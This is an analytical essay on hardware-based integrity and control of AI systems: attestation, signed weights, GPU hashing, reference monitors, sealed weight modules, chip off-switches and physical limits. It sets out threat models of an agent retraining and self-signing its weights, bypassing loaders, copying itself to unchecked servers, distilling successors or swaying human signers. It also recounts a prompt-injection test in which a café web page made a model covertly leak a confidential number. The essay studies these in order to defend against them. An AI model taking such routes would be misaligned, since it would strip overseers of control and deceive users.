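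Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere read this record and trust it. The verifier sends a random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The hardware signs that number and the measurements with a key that software cannot extract. The verifier then checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates and compares the measurements with the values it expects. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, use attestation for confidential virtual machines, each of which runs a complete guest operating system inside a trusted execution environment. The verifier needs the measurements because it learns little about the rest of the machine from proof that a chip is genuine. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi (2026), in *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity*, note that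 a partial modification can still compromise a device with authentic chips.

A report doesn't restrict a server by itself, but someone can use it as a barrier by withholding a decryption key until the report is correct. In Shiina and colleagues' design, a separate service holds the key to users' stored conversations and releases it only to a server whose measurement matches the approved one. An operator could encrypt a model's weights and control the key in the same way. An altered server would still start, but it couldn't decrypt the weights.

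Vandenberghe and colleagues built a version that works without a network. The model's distributor burns a secret key into the device's fuses, where only software in the processor's protected area can use it. The model arrives encrypted and signed, and a program in the protected area checks the signature before decrypting and running the model. They aim to prevent theft and do not consider physical attacks. They tested small image-recognition models on an NVIDIA Jetson board. The protected area's operating system does not let a program start extra threads, so a large language model would need a different setup.

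### What to measure in a language model

Secure boot on an ordinary server usually checks nothing beyond the operating system, which leaves out everything that makes the server an AI system. Shiina and colleagues extend the chain of checks to the model. Their approved software image contains the expected digests of the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into numbered pieces for the model. A loader compares the downloaded files with these digests, and the inference program may load the model only if they match.

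This leaves out some things that change behaviour. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the main weights and an adapter together. For each answer, the system also signs a record that ties the model, the input and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to the output. The table combines the two designs.

| Part | What an unnoticed change could do | Who checks it, and how |
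|---|---|---|
| Weights | Change any answer | Shiina and colleagues: digest before loading |
| Inference code | Produce output that the weights would not give | Shiina and colleagues: digests of the software images, covered by attestation |
| Tokenizer | Make the model receive different words from those the user typed | Shiina and colleagues: digest before loading |
| Adapter | Change behaviour while the main weights stay the same | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*: hashed with the main weights |
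| System prompt | Change the standing instructions | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*: part of the signed record |
| Tool permissions | Let the same model reach more files or services | Shiina and colleagues, in part: attestation covers start-up commands and attached storage |
| Stored memory | Carry a bad instruction into later sessions | No fixed digest is possible, because the contents change with use |

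Adapters and prompts are small, so hashing them takes almost no time. Deciding which digests to accept is harder when each customer has a different adapter and the operator rewrites the prompt every week. Stored memory is even harder to check because the model is allowed to add to it. Encryption can stop outsiders from editing the memory, but nobody can tell from a digest whether a new note is harmful.

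### What model signing and AI chips cover today

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains how Sigstore, a framework for signing software, is used to sign a model. The developer hashes the model's files, puts the digest into a short statement and signs the statement. Sigstore ties the signature to the signer's identity and records it in a log. Anyone who downloads the model can hash the files again and check the signature. This would reveal a change made on the website hosting the model, during the download, or later on the user's disk. Gan and Ghodsi cite the case of a ByteDance intern who sabotaged the company's models as a reason to check files regularly even inside a company.

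Spoczynski and Melara (2025) object in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that current methods check only the model file and ignore the software around it. They also say that no current system can verify a combination of models, adapters and prompts assembled while the service is running and still check each part efficiently. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* has since covered a simpler case, with one adapter and one fixed prompt.

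AI chips can already supply part of the evidence. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential-computing mode and can attest to its own state. In Shiina and colleagues' service, a program inside the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation, and the inference software starts only if the check succeeds. But identifying the weights still depends on software. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a similar server, where the hardware attests to the server's code, the server calculates the digest of the weights it has loaded, and the verifier trusts the digest because it has checked the code. A flaw in that code could make the digest worthless even if the chip worked correctly.

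Much more code has to be correct than the few kilobytes that have to be unchangeable. Shiina and colleagues wrote a checker to confirm that one part of their service cannot release users' data without recording it. The blocks of code it checks come to 184 lines, but following their calls into libraries took it through 4,706 compiled functions, with more than 41,000 elementary operations. Even then, the researchers trust the inference server and the code that passes requests to it without checking them. The small-root view is right that a manufacturer needs to make very little code unchangeable, but it can make trusting the machine sound easier than it is.

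In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues are also cautious about the chips. They consider a harder use, in which rival states check each other's AI work and a state may try to cheat. They say that some of the necessary features are already common, but that unsolved problems remain. Someone still has to develop thoroughly vetted, open designs for secure boot and confidential computing, get them into leading AI chips, and find a way to verify what a chip is running when its owner is trying to disguise it.

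### How long it takes to hash a terabyte

To check weights, a program has to read all of them. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model of 8,623 MB, takes up to 26 seconds on a conventional processor, depending on the algorithm. At the slowest of these speeds, about 332 MB a second, a terabyte would take

1,000,000 MB ÷ 332 MB per second ≈ 3,000 seconds,

or 50 minutes. An operator who had to wait that long at every restart might well turn the check off. SHA-256 would be faster, since modern processors have special instructions for it.

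Gan and Ghodsi moved the hashing to the GPU. A standard hash goes through a file in order, because each step needs the result of the one before, and this leaves most of a GPU idle, so they used a Merkle tree instead. The GPU cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this until one digest remains. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so this takes about 20 rounds.

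The layers of a loaded model are scattered around the GPU's memory. In the simplest version of the program, the GPU first copies them into one continuous area, which needs another 8,623 MB for GPT2-XL. A better version uses a table of addresses to hash each layer where it is, and needs 54 MB extra. On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, this version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the conventional processor, with the smallest gain for SHA-256. Four types of GPU gave identical digests, which matters because a user's hardware may differ from the developer's.

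The 269-fold gain was for GPT2-XL with the algorithm SHA3. If the 26 seconds is also for SHA3, which seems likely, the GPU hashed about 89 GB a second and would need 11 seconds for a terabyte. Each card has only 48 GB of memory, so a terabyte would have to be spread over 21 cards. If each card hashed its own share, the calculation would take about half a second plus the time to combine the results. These figures are extrapolated from a model with 1.6 billion weights, the largest that Gan and Ghodsi tried. Hashing would then no longer be the main delay, because moving a terabyte over one link between a processor and a GPU takes 31 seconds at the 32 GB a second that Spoczynski and Melara give.

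Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose a similar design and claim it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, while Gan and Ghodsi's best result works out to about 11 milliseconds. Memory speed alone would not rule out the Intel claim on the fastest GPUs, but meeting it would require hashing more than ten times as fast as Gan and Ghodsi measured. The Intel design also depends on hardware attestation that covers the GPU, which Spoczynski and Melara list as a future feature.

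### Between the check and the calculation

A check at loading establishes what the weights were at that moment, but they could change before they are used. Security engineers call this weakness a time-of-check-to-time-of-use gap. Spoczynski and Melara describe the usual case, in which the main processor hashes the file and then sends the weights to the GPU. Anyone who can change the data between the hash and its use by the GPU can get unapproved weights past the check.

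Their own example code leaves a gap between checking the model and loading it. The loading function opens the model file and hashes it, then opens it again to load the weights. A program that swapped the file between the two readings could have one model approved and another loaded. The listing is abridged, and a careful engineer would read the file into memory once, then hash and load that copy, but the example shows how easily even specialists can make this mistake.

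A longer gap follows loading, because a server may then run for weeks. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* hashes the weights once at startup and uses the same digest for every later answer. If anything changed the weights in memory after startup, the signed record attached to later answers would be false. A trusted execution environment is meant to stop the host from changing the weights, but it isn't meant to stop an AI system running inside it.

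One remedy is to repeat the check at intervals. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that does this every 30 seconds. At the speed estimated above, hashing a full 48 GB card would take about half a second, or roughly 2% of the GPU's time. A change that lasted less than 30 seconds could still go undetected. The checking program also has to be out of the AI system's reach, or the system could alter it first.

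Other researchers check a watermark or the results of a computation instead of the digest. *AttestLLM* (2025) is for models on phones and other consumer devices. The vendor hides a watermark in the weights, and code in a trusted execution environment looks for it periodically while the model runs. If any of the watermark is missing, the device blocks the model. This can detect that a whole model has been replaced, but a small edit that left the watermark intact would presumably pass. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) treats the GPU as untrusted. A trusted processor checks the GPU's results for the attention step before using them, so tampering on the GPU would matter only if the altered results passed the check.

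A chip with hardwired weights has no gap of this kind for its main weights, because it has no writable copy of them. This is an advantage of fixing the whole model. The small-root design has to make up for it with repeated checks or strict control over write access to the GPU's memory.

### Following one change through the chain

Suppose a coding agent runs on a server with secure boot, attestation and signed weights, and has permission to write to the disk. It trains an improved version of itself and saves the new weights over the old file.

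At the next start, the loader hashes the changed weights file and gets a new digest. The old signature does not match, so the loader rejects the file. The agent could create its own key and sign the new weights, but the loader accepts only the keys on its list. If the agent adds its key to the list, or replaces the loader with one that skips the check, it changes software that an earlier stage verifies. Each stage is verified by the one before it, back to the boot ROM, which the agent cannot change.

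The agent could also try to avoid the chain by writing the new weights straight into the GPU's memory after the check, if its privileges allow that, or by copying them to a rented server with no such checks. Outside services that demand attestation could refuse to deal with the copy, though. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a stricter policy, in which AI chips would not operate without a licence. That would prevent the agent from using some other machines, but only once most of the chips in use had the feature.

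The agent's remaining option is the official one, which is to ask for a signature. Somebody with the private key has to decide whether to sign the new weights, and if they do, every check on the machine will accept them. On this hardware, whether an AI system can rewrite itself therefore depends on whether it can get a signature.

### Who holds the key

How much protection signing gives depends on how the developer signs. Spoczynski and Melara want models to be signed automatically as they are built and released, so that signing causes no delay. In their example code, the training program saves a new version of the model, reads the location of a private key from its settings and signs the result without a person's approval. An AI system that controlled this program could sign any weights without breaking any cryptography.

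Gan and Ghodsi copy the private key into GPU memory to sign there. They assume the developer's machine is secure, which is reasonable when the threat is an outsider who tampers with downloads. It is a poor assumption if the AI system that needs the signature runs on the same GPU. It would be safer to keep the key on a separate device that the AI system cannot reach, and to have that device sign only after a person approves the digest.

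The person who signs each update can still be influenced. Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading billions of weights, so the signer has to rely on test results and a description of the change. If the AI system ran the tests or wrote the description, it has influenced the decision without needing the signing key. Once the signer trusts the system after many good updates, it may not need to deceive anyone, because people tend to approve routine requests quickly.

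Hardware can give the signer better evidence. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a prototype that attests to operations on a model, including fine-tuning, quantisation (storing the weights in fewer bits) and evaluation. A signer could then confirm that the new weights came from the stated model and data, and that the reported scores came from testing those weights. The attestation itself takes about a second. The signer would still have to decide whether the data and tests were good.

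A developer could also require several signatures, for example one from the training team and one from an outside evaluator, so that an AI system would have to influence two organisations instead of one. This seems more useful than strengthening the boot ROM, because it is already the hardest part for software to attack. Spoczynski and Melara discuss signatures from many parties but do not implement them.

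### Models that keep learning

Signed weights work well for a model that changes a few times a year. In continual learning, a model updates its weights from experience while in use, and every update invalidates the signature. A model that updated once a minute would need 1,440 new signatures a day.

Faster hashing solves only part of this problem. With a Merkle tree, changing one block of GPT2-XL requires a new digest for that block and about 20 more up to the top of the tree, instead of a million. Spoczynski and Melara rely on this to recheck models after small updates. If training adjusts every weight slightly, the GPU has to hash everything again, which it can do quickly. But people would still have to review the 1,440 updates, however fast the hashing is.

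The developer could sign the learning program instead, and let that program sign its own results. A valid signature would then show only that the approved program had produced the weights, not that anyone had inspected them. Anyone who controlled the program's training data could still steer the model without altering any signed code. The developer could also keep the main weights signed and put all new learning into adapters or stored notes. The signature would stay valid, but it would cover less and less of what determines the system's behaviour.

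Collecting the changes and reviewing them in batches would fit a fixed root better. A model could gather experience for a month, and its developer could then train, test and sign a new version from it. Wright and colleagues suggested the same approach for new generations of hardware. The drawback is that the model would learn nothing permanent between releases, which continual learning is supposed to change.

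### What a valid signature shows

Critics object that a signature shows where a model came from but not whether it is safe. A developer can sign a model that has a hidden flaw, and every later check will only confirm that the flawed model hasn't changed.

In one example, Shiina and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, on an H100 in confidential-computing mode, with the checks described above. A user gave the model a confidential reference number and asked it not to send the number to any external service. Later, the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to open a second address with the reference number in it, and not to mention this step. The model followed the instruction, although its system prompt told it to treat such pages as data, not instructions. Its reply to the user contained only the opening hours. Attestation could not detect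 the leak because nobody had changed the weights or the code.

Defenders of signing can accept all of this, because a signature is only supposed to show who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Safety testing depends on that assurance, since a test of one set of weights is no guide to a server that may be running another. In *Attestable Audit*, an auditor tests a model, for example on its resistance to planted instructions like the café's, and issues a certificate that links the scores to the digest of the weights. A user can then confirm that the server is running the model with those scores. How useful the scores are still depends on the test. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about international rules, where even perfect proof that a model scored below some limit would not show whether the limit was the right one.

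I think the defenders have the better of this argument, as long as nobody sells signing as more than it is.

Attested software can also enforce simple rules on what a model does. In the café test, Shiina and colleagues' software had to record every outgoing request before sending it. The user could later check the log and find the reference number in the second request. A service in a separate trusted execution environment kept the log, so the user could detect it if the operator removed the entry.

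## The case for putting the parts on separate hardware

With signed weights, somebody has to approve every change to the model. Some engineers would instead let the model change freely and put the component that limits it on hardware the model cannot write to. The separate log of outgoing requests in Shiina and colleagues' café test worked this way. An AI system could then retrain itself every night, and its requests would still pass through the same component. That component would have to be impossible to bypass or rewrite, and someone would have to write rules that catch the harms people care about.

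### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write and run their own programs, so a hostile user would already be past the locked doors and the login. An AI agent that can run code on its own server is in much the same position. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device.

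The monitor checks a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Each entry lists the permitted operations. An AI agent's row might let it read its weights file, read and write its notes, and run a web browser. If the agent tried to write to the weights file, the monitor would block it because the entry permits only reading.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

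- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635, failed on these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, which was a simple kind of monitoring. But a program had to go through the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check turned off. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have made the monitor between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions long, too many to check completely, and several teams of testers had already broken into the system. An ordinary AI server has the same weakness, because its operating system and GPU driver can reach the weights and are far too large to verify.

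Anderson also doubted that teams trying to break into a system could ever show it to be secure. If they get in, they have found a flaw, but if they fail, the owner still doesn't know whether the system has any. None of the known teams had failed. The concept assumes that the hardware works, guards protect the building, and the system has correctly identified whoever is making the request.

### Separate machines, and one processor that imitates them

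Later designs put the monitor in a security kernel, a small core of the operating system that applied one set of rules to everything. Rushby pointed out in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) that useful programs kept needing exceptions. The printer program, for example, needed a high clearance to read everybody's files, but it couldn't delete the lower-level files it had printed, because the rules prevented a program with a high clearance from changing anything at a lower level. Designers let such programs break the rules, so somebody had to verify those programs as well.

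Rushby suggested starting with physically separate machines joined by only a few cables. Each user would have a private computer connected to a shared file server. Only the file server would have to enforce the rules on files, and it would run a single program, which people could realistically verify.

His example of an encryption device is closer to the AI case. The device sits between a computer and a network, and its job is to keep unencrypted data off the network. It consists of four boxes:

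1. One box handles traffic from the computer. Its software is too large to verify.
2. Another encrypts the data.
3. Another sends the encrypted data over the network. It needs to know where each packet is going, so a bypass carries the packet headers to it unencrypted.
4. A small censor on the bypass lets through only what looks like a legitimate header.

The large program could smuggle secrets out through the bypass only by disguising them as headers. The censor can cut the rate of such leaks to an acceptable level, but it doesn't stop them completely. The censor is also the only software in the device that anyone has to trust. An AI model could take the place of the large program, with a censor on the cable to its tools.

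Separate machines are expensive, so Rushby also described a separation kernel, a small program that imitates them on one processor. It gives each component its own region of memory and lets components communicate only over specified channels. The trusted components control what may be sent over those channels, which leaves the kernel with a simpler job than an ordinary security kernel.

*A Distributed Secure System* (Rushby and Randell, 1983) applied these ideas to a network of standard Unix computers. The design left the computers unmodified and put a small trusted device between each one and the network. The computers could run at full speed, while general-purpose operating systems built on a security kernel ran three to ten times slower than ordinary ones. A model on its own GPUs could likewise run at full speed, with delays only when it sent something out.

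Rushby and Randell also separated activities in time by resetting a computer before using it for something else. Such a reset would discard any changes an AI system had made to itself on that machine. The more recent Guillotine proposal would run a possibly hostile model under a small supervising program, on hardware designed to keep that program out of the model's reach.

### Separating code from data

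Most computers keep programs and data in the same memory. An attacker can exploit this by sending a program machine code as data and then getting the processor to run it. The usual defence is to mark each block of memory as writable or executable, but never both. The processor enforces the marks, but the operating system sets them, so an attacker who controls the operating system can change them.

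Some small controllers have physically separate memories for instructions and data, a design known as the Harvard architecture. An ordinary write command cannot reach the instruction memory because the wires it uses lead only to the data memory. But many of these chips have a special command for rewriting the instruction memory, so that the manufacturer can install updates. Unless the manufacturer locks that command, a program can use it to alter the code.

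Neither arrangement protects a language model by itself. A processor reads the model's weights as data and never executes them, so a ban on executing writable memory doesn't stop a program from changing them. An AI system can also rewrite a scaffold written in Python without breaking the rule, because the processor executes the Python interpreter, which reads the script as data. To protect the weights, the hardware would have to keep them in a separate memory from the model's inputs and working values.

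### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store a model's weights and do all the calculations that use them. It resembles the hardware security modules that banks use to protect cryptographic keys. Those modules sign data on request but never reveal the key.

The chip in the module would hold the weights in a write-once store. Inputs, intermediate values and outputs would go in a separate memory, and fixed pathways between the two would keep weight data from leaking across. The chip would have no operating system, no driver and no general-purpose instructions. An independent monitor would raise a fault if it detected an invalid operation.

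The scaffold, stored notes and tools would stay on ordinary computers outside the module. They could use the module only through a short list of commands, mainly one that accepts an input and returns tokens. Gekker and colleagues want to prevent theft above all, so they suggest restricting even this command. The module might return only the few most likely tokens, withhold the model's reasoning or add noise to its answers.

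Because the module has no write command, an AI system that took over the whole server around it would still have no means of changing the weights inside. However, Gekker and colleagues allow for functions besides running the model. If fine-tuning were one of those functions, the AI system could try to use it to change the weights.

The agenda also leaves open who would control updates. Owners would need to patch the module and change its keys, and the hardware vendor, which manages the keys in today's trusted execution environments, might not be the right party to do this. The agenda does not specify whether anyone could clear the write-once store to install a new model. If nobody could, every release would need new hardware, as with Taalas's chips. Anyone who could clear the store would have much the same power as the holder of a signing key.

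Capacity is another problem. A typical GPU has about 100 MB of on-chip memory, so a model with 8 billion one-byte weights would need about 80 chips. The designers would need much denser storage, or separate memory chips inside the sealed module with some protection for the connections between them.

No such module exists yet, and Gekker and colleagues expect it to take several years to reach production. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years just for casings that could resist a well-funded state. The casing would have to hold something like a full GPU, which is more complex than the chips in today's security modules. O'Gara and colleagues add that AI chips give off far more heat than ordinary hardware, and that the casing must release this heat without giving attackers a way in. They also mention memory that wipes itself when it detects tampering, which designers might adapt for AI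 hardware.

An operator could apply the same separation to a whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) divides a facility into partitions linked by data diodes, which physically carry data in only one direction. RAND considers proven technology sufficient to build such a facility today, and recommends detailed design and prototyping. The facility's fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access would suit national security work better than a public chatbot.

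Even a perfect module would not stop an AI system from building a successor elsewhere. The system could collect its own answers from the module and train a new model on ordinary GPUs to imitate them, a method called distillation. Gekker and colleagues treat distillation as an open problem because the module must give answers to be useful.

### A processor that checks the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting the checker, rather than the weights, on separate hardware. They would add a guarantee processor to each accelerator (a GPU or similar AI chip) to monitor how people use the accelerator and check that use against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware from physical tampering. The aim is to let an AI developer prove to a regulator or a rival country that it is keeping to an agreement,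 without revealing its models.

The version proposed for stronger guarantees gives the guarantee processor direct access to the accelerator's data path, possibly through a modified network card. The processor can then monitor the data going in and out instead of relying on the accelerator's reports about itself. Like Rushby's censor, it is a small device on the connection to a much larger one that nobody can verify.

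The rules can change only if enough members of a group named in advance approve. An update can also alter the conditions for accepting later updates, so one bad decision by the group could weaken the checks on every update after it.

The enclosure has to be stronger to back a promise about future use than to verify past use. To verify past use, it only has to show visible traces of tampering, since inspectors would notice if someone had opened a large number of devices. Traces are not enough for a promise about future use, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could break open the enclosure and carry on. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker gets through.

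One rule that they work out in detail is a count of the arithmetic operations used in training. It could stop an AI system from training a large successor in secret, but would be much weaker against small changes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text. For a model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuning on a million tokens takes

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations,

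while training it from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes 15 million times as many. A limit low enough to catch the fine-tuning would also block almost all ordinary use, since simply running the model takes about a third as many operations per token. To catch fine-tuning, the guarantee processor would have to recognise training from the data it sees, or compare the weights with an approved digest.

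Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to add the system, and the more secure ones take longer:

- Manufacturers could build the guarantee processor into new accelerators. This gives the best security and access to data, but designing it in would take one to four years, and older chips would stay useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. That makes 3.7 to 7.9 years before the new chips had displaced the old.
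- Engineers could attach separate hardware to existing accelerators. This is quicker, but an attacker may find it easier to disconnect.
- Chipmakers could change the accelerator's firmware, which would rely on whatever physical protection the chip already has.
- Third parties could run checking software on the host's main processor, inside a trusted execution environment. This needs no new hardware.

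The system was meant to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which favoured designs that could be built quickly. An attached guarantee processor could read the accelerator's memory directly, since NVIDIA supports this for third-party hardware. But NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode currently blocks such access, so the protection that stops outsiders from reading the weights would also stop the guarantee processor. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures power use from outside the accelerator, which is much less than the complete system.

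### Off-switches spread through the chip

An attacker who disables a single guarantee processor gets past the whole system. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would therefore build thousands of independent security blocks into each accelerator. Each block controls some minor but necessary operation, such as sending a packet of data left or right across the chip:

1. When the power comes on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and its operation is disabled.
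2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, and the chip sends it to an outside authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key in mask ROM and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the operation stops until another licence arrives.

The random number has the same purpose as in attestation. The block stops by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a stolen chip in a shielded room.

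Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits next to them, whereas one gap is usually enough to get through a defence. Some blocks could use different cryptography, or none, so that finding one flaw would not defeat them all.

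The blocks share the chip with the circuits that run the AI system, but they are separate in that software cannot write to their logic. The random numbers and licences are the only interface. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kB and acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry about secrets leaving this way. At 16 bytes per number, 10 kB covers about 600 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would need 160 kB. An AI system that controlled the circuit collecting the numbers could send its own data instead, but the chip would then get no valid licence.

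Nobody can replace the public keys in the chips after manufacture, so a thief who copied the matching private key could license those chips for as long as they worked. If the authoriser lost every copy of the private key, the chips would be permanently useless. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to act together to sign.

The off-switch controls whether a chip runs but has no effect on what runs on it. An AI system could rewrite itself on a licensed chip until somebody noticed and refused the next licence. Petrie wants licences to last for days so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work, but this would also let the AI system continue for days. He leaves it to future work to develop licences that cover only specified weights. He reports no prototype, and adding the design to real accelerators would need their manufacturers'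 help and probably take years.

### Limiting physical quantities instead of defining harm

The rules in these proposals concern signatures, commands and counts of operations, and none of them refers to harm. Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that nobody can specify harm completely in software, and that engineers should limit physical quantities such as speed and force.

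Part of this argument concerns whether an AI system can check that it has understood its instructions. Young models the problem with terms that each have two possible meanings and rules about which meanings can occur together. Finding a consistent reading is then NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A system that answers quickly must be using shortcuts that may fail in some cases. However, this result is about the worst case, and programs often solve large problems of this kind in practice, so it doesn't show that checking ordinary instructions is hopeless.

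The rest of the argument uses information theory. Let O stand for whether something is really harmful, and I for the AI system's specification of harm. H(O) is the uncertainty about O, measured in bits, and I(O; I) is the amount of that uncertainty which the specification removes. Young concludes that for any ambiguous concept outside the system,

I(O; I) < H(O).

Suppose half the cases are harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit, and the specification correctly classifies 90% of both harmful and harmless cases. It then removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. Young proposes measuring alignment as the uncertainty removed divided by H(O), which is about 0.53 here.

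The inequality does not prove that the specification must be incomplete. The standard theorem that Young cites shows only that the specification cannot remove more uncertainty about O than there is. It removes less only if some uncertainty remains once the specification is known, which is what the argument was meant to prove. It is still very plausible that nobody can define harm completely, but the evidence comes from cases such as those in centuries of medical ethics, not from the mathematics. An incomplete definition can also be useful. The ratio gives no extra weight to severe harms, so a specification that missed a few catastrophes could score better than one that missed many minor injuries.

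Young would put limits on speed, force and reach into hardware that works regardless of the software. A circuit breaker, for example, trips at a set current, whatever caused it. For an AI system that controls a robot, such a limit can reduce injuries. A 10 kg arm moving at 1 metre a second has ½ × 10 × 1² = 5 joules of kinetic energy. If hardware limits the arm to a quarter of that speed, it has at most about 0.3 joules, even if the AI system has rewritten all its software.

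The framework is for machines that move, and Young presents it as work in progress. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are probably data rate, electrical power and running time. The table shows how some limits of both kinds fare against particular harms.

| Harm | Quantity to limit | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A robot arm hits a worker | Speed and force | Reduces the injury directly |
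| A robot gives a patient the wrong drug | Volume of the dose | Prevents a large overdose, but cannot tell one drug from another |
| An AI system copies 100 GB of weights to another site | Outgoing data rate | At 10 kB a second, the copy takes about 116 days |
| An AI system sends out a 16-character password | Outgoing data rate | None at the same limit, since it takes under 2 milliseconds |
| An AI system trains a large successor | Power, or number of operations | Can prevent the training on that machine |
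| An AI system persuades an employee to sign a bad update | Running time, perhaps | Very little, since one message may be enough |

A limit of 10 kB a second still allows roughly 2,500 tokens of text a second, more than enough for a single user, so it makes stealing the weights much slower while barely affecting ordinary work. Physical limits are effective against harms that grow with quantity, such as collisions and large data transfers. They do little against harms that depend on meaning, because a dangerous message can be as short as a harmless one.

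The limit must also cover every route to the harm, just as Anderson required every access to go through the monitor. A robot with a slow, weak arm can still press the button that starts a powerful machine, and a data limit on one cable is useless if the server can send the data over another.

### Whether a network has a safety part that could be fixed

Ordinary training doesn't separate the weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests from the rest, so there is no distinct set to lock while the others keep learning. According to Gekker and colleagues, many safeguards are in the weights or in closely coupled layers of parameters. A fairly small number of fine-tuning examples can remove these safeguards while the model keeps its full capabilities.

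One reason is that refusing and helping use much of the same knowledge. A model has to recognise that a passage of chemistry describes a poison both to refuse a request for help with one and to help a chemistry student. Training adjusts the weights together to improve the answers, and nothing requires it to keep the two uses separate.

Suppose a developer finds and locks a group of weights that detects dangerous requests. The group outputs 1 for a dangerous request and 0 for any other. A later layer multiplies the output by 5, and the model refuses if the result is more than 3. If fine-tuning changes the 5 to 0, the model never refuses, even though the locked detector still works. To prevent this, the developer would have to lock everything between the detector and the final answer. In a real network, that could be most of the later layers, which also do the model's other work.

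Developers can try to train a division into the network. In a method called gradient routing, certain training texts, such as instructions for growing dangerous viruses, update only one chosen block of weights. The developer can then delete that block and leave most of the model's other abilities intact. But the method doesn't create a safety component that would keep working while the other weights changed, and the model could relearn the deleted material from new training.

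A developer who wants a fixed safety component can instead make it a separate model, with its own weights on its own hardware, that checks every output of the main model. The main model could retrain itself completely without affecting the checker's weights or the wiring that forces outputs through the checker. This arrangement meets Anderson's requirements that nobody can tamper with the checker and that every access goes through it. It fails his requirement that the checker can be completely analyzed, because a neural network able to judge meaning has far too many weights for anyone to verify what it will let through. The main model might also learn to phrase a harmful output in a way that the checker accepts.

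## The case that fixed hardware protects stored bits and leaves behaviour open

If a model learned to phrase harmful outputs so that a fixed checker accepted them, its behaviour would get worse without a single protected bit changing. Sceptics think this problem is general. In their view, fixed hardware keeps certain stored bits the same but settles very little about what the system does. Their argument has four steps:

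1. A fixed processor runs any program that fits in its memory.
2. A model with fixed weights can treat its input as a program, so it works much like a fixed processor.
3. A system that cannot edit itself can build or instruct another system.
4. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to get round any fixed part that obstructs it.

### A fixed processor can run any program

In 1936, Alan Turing described a simple imaginary computer. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, the table gives the symbol to write, the next state, and whether to move left or right. Turing then designed a universal machine. Its table never changes, but it can imitate any other such machine by following a description that the user writes on the tape. The fixed table can be tiny. A universal machine that Neary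 and Woods published in 2009 has 15 states and two symbols, so its table needs at most 30 entries.

Stored-program computers, which engineers have built since the late 1940s, apply the same idea. The program sits in memory as data, and fixed circuits fetch and carry out its instructions one after another. Users can install new software without replacing the processor, so locking the processor's circuits doesn't limit what the software can do.

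Banning programs that rewrite their own instructions would not limit an AI system's behaviour either. Classical theory shows that ordinary code can simulate self-modifying code by storing the changing instructions as data and interpreting them. Morse and Kozsik (2026) note this in *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, but add that the theory leaves out timing. They argue that on a real processor, faithfully imitating timed self-modifying code takes detectably longer, and they use this to design checks that rely on a trusted clock.

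The sceptics are right about processors and GPUs, but some circuits don't run programs. The security block in Petrie's off-switch design checks a signature and counts down an allowance, and no input can make it do anything else unless it has a design flaw. A chip with hardwired weights looks similar because it performs the same multiplications for every token, but whether it is similar depends on what a language model can do with its input.

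### A frozen model can interpret its input

A language model that reads a limited amount of text and always gives the same output for the same text is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that adding a read-write memory removes this limit. With its weights unchanged, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B simulated Neary and Woods's universal machine, but the model did only part of the computation because ordinary software outside it interpreted its outputs.

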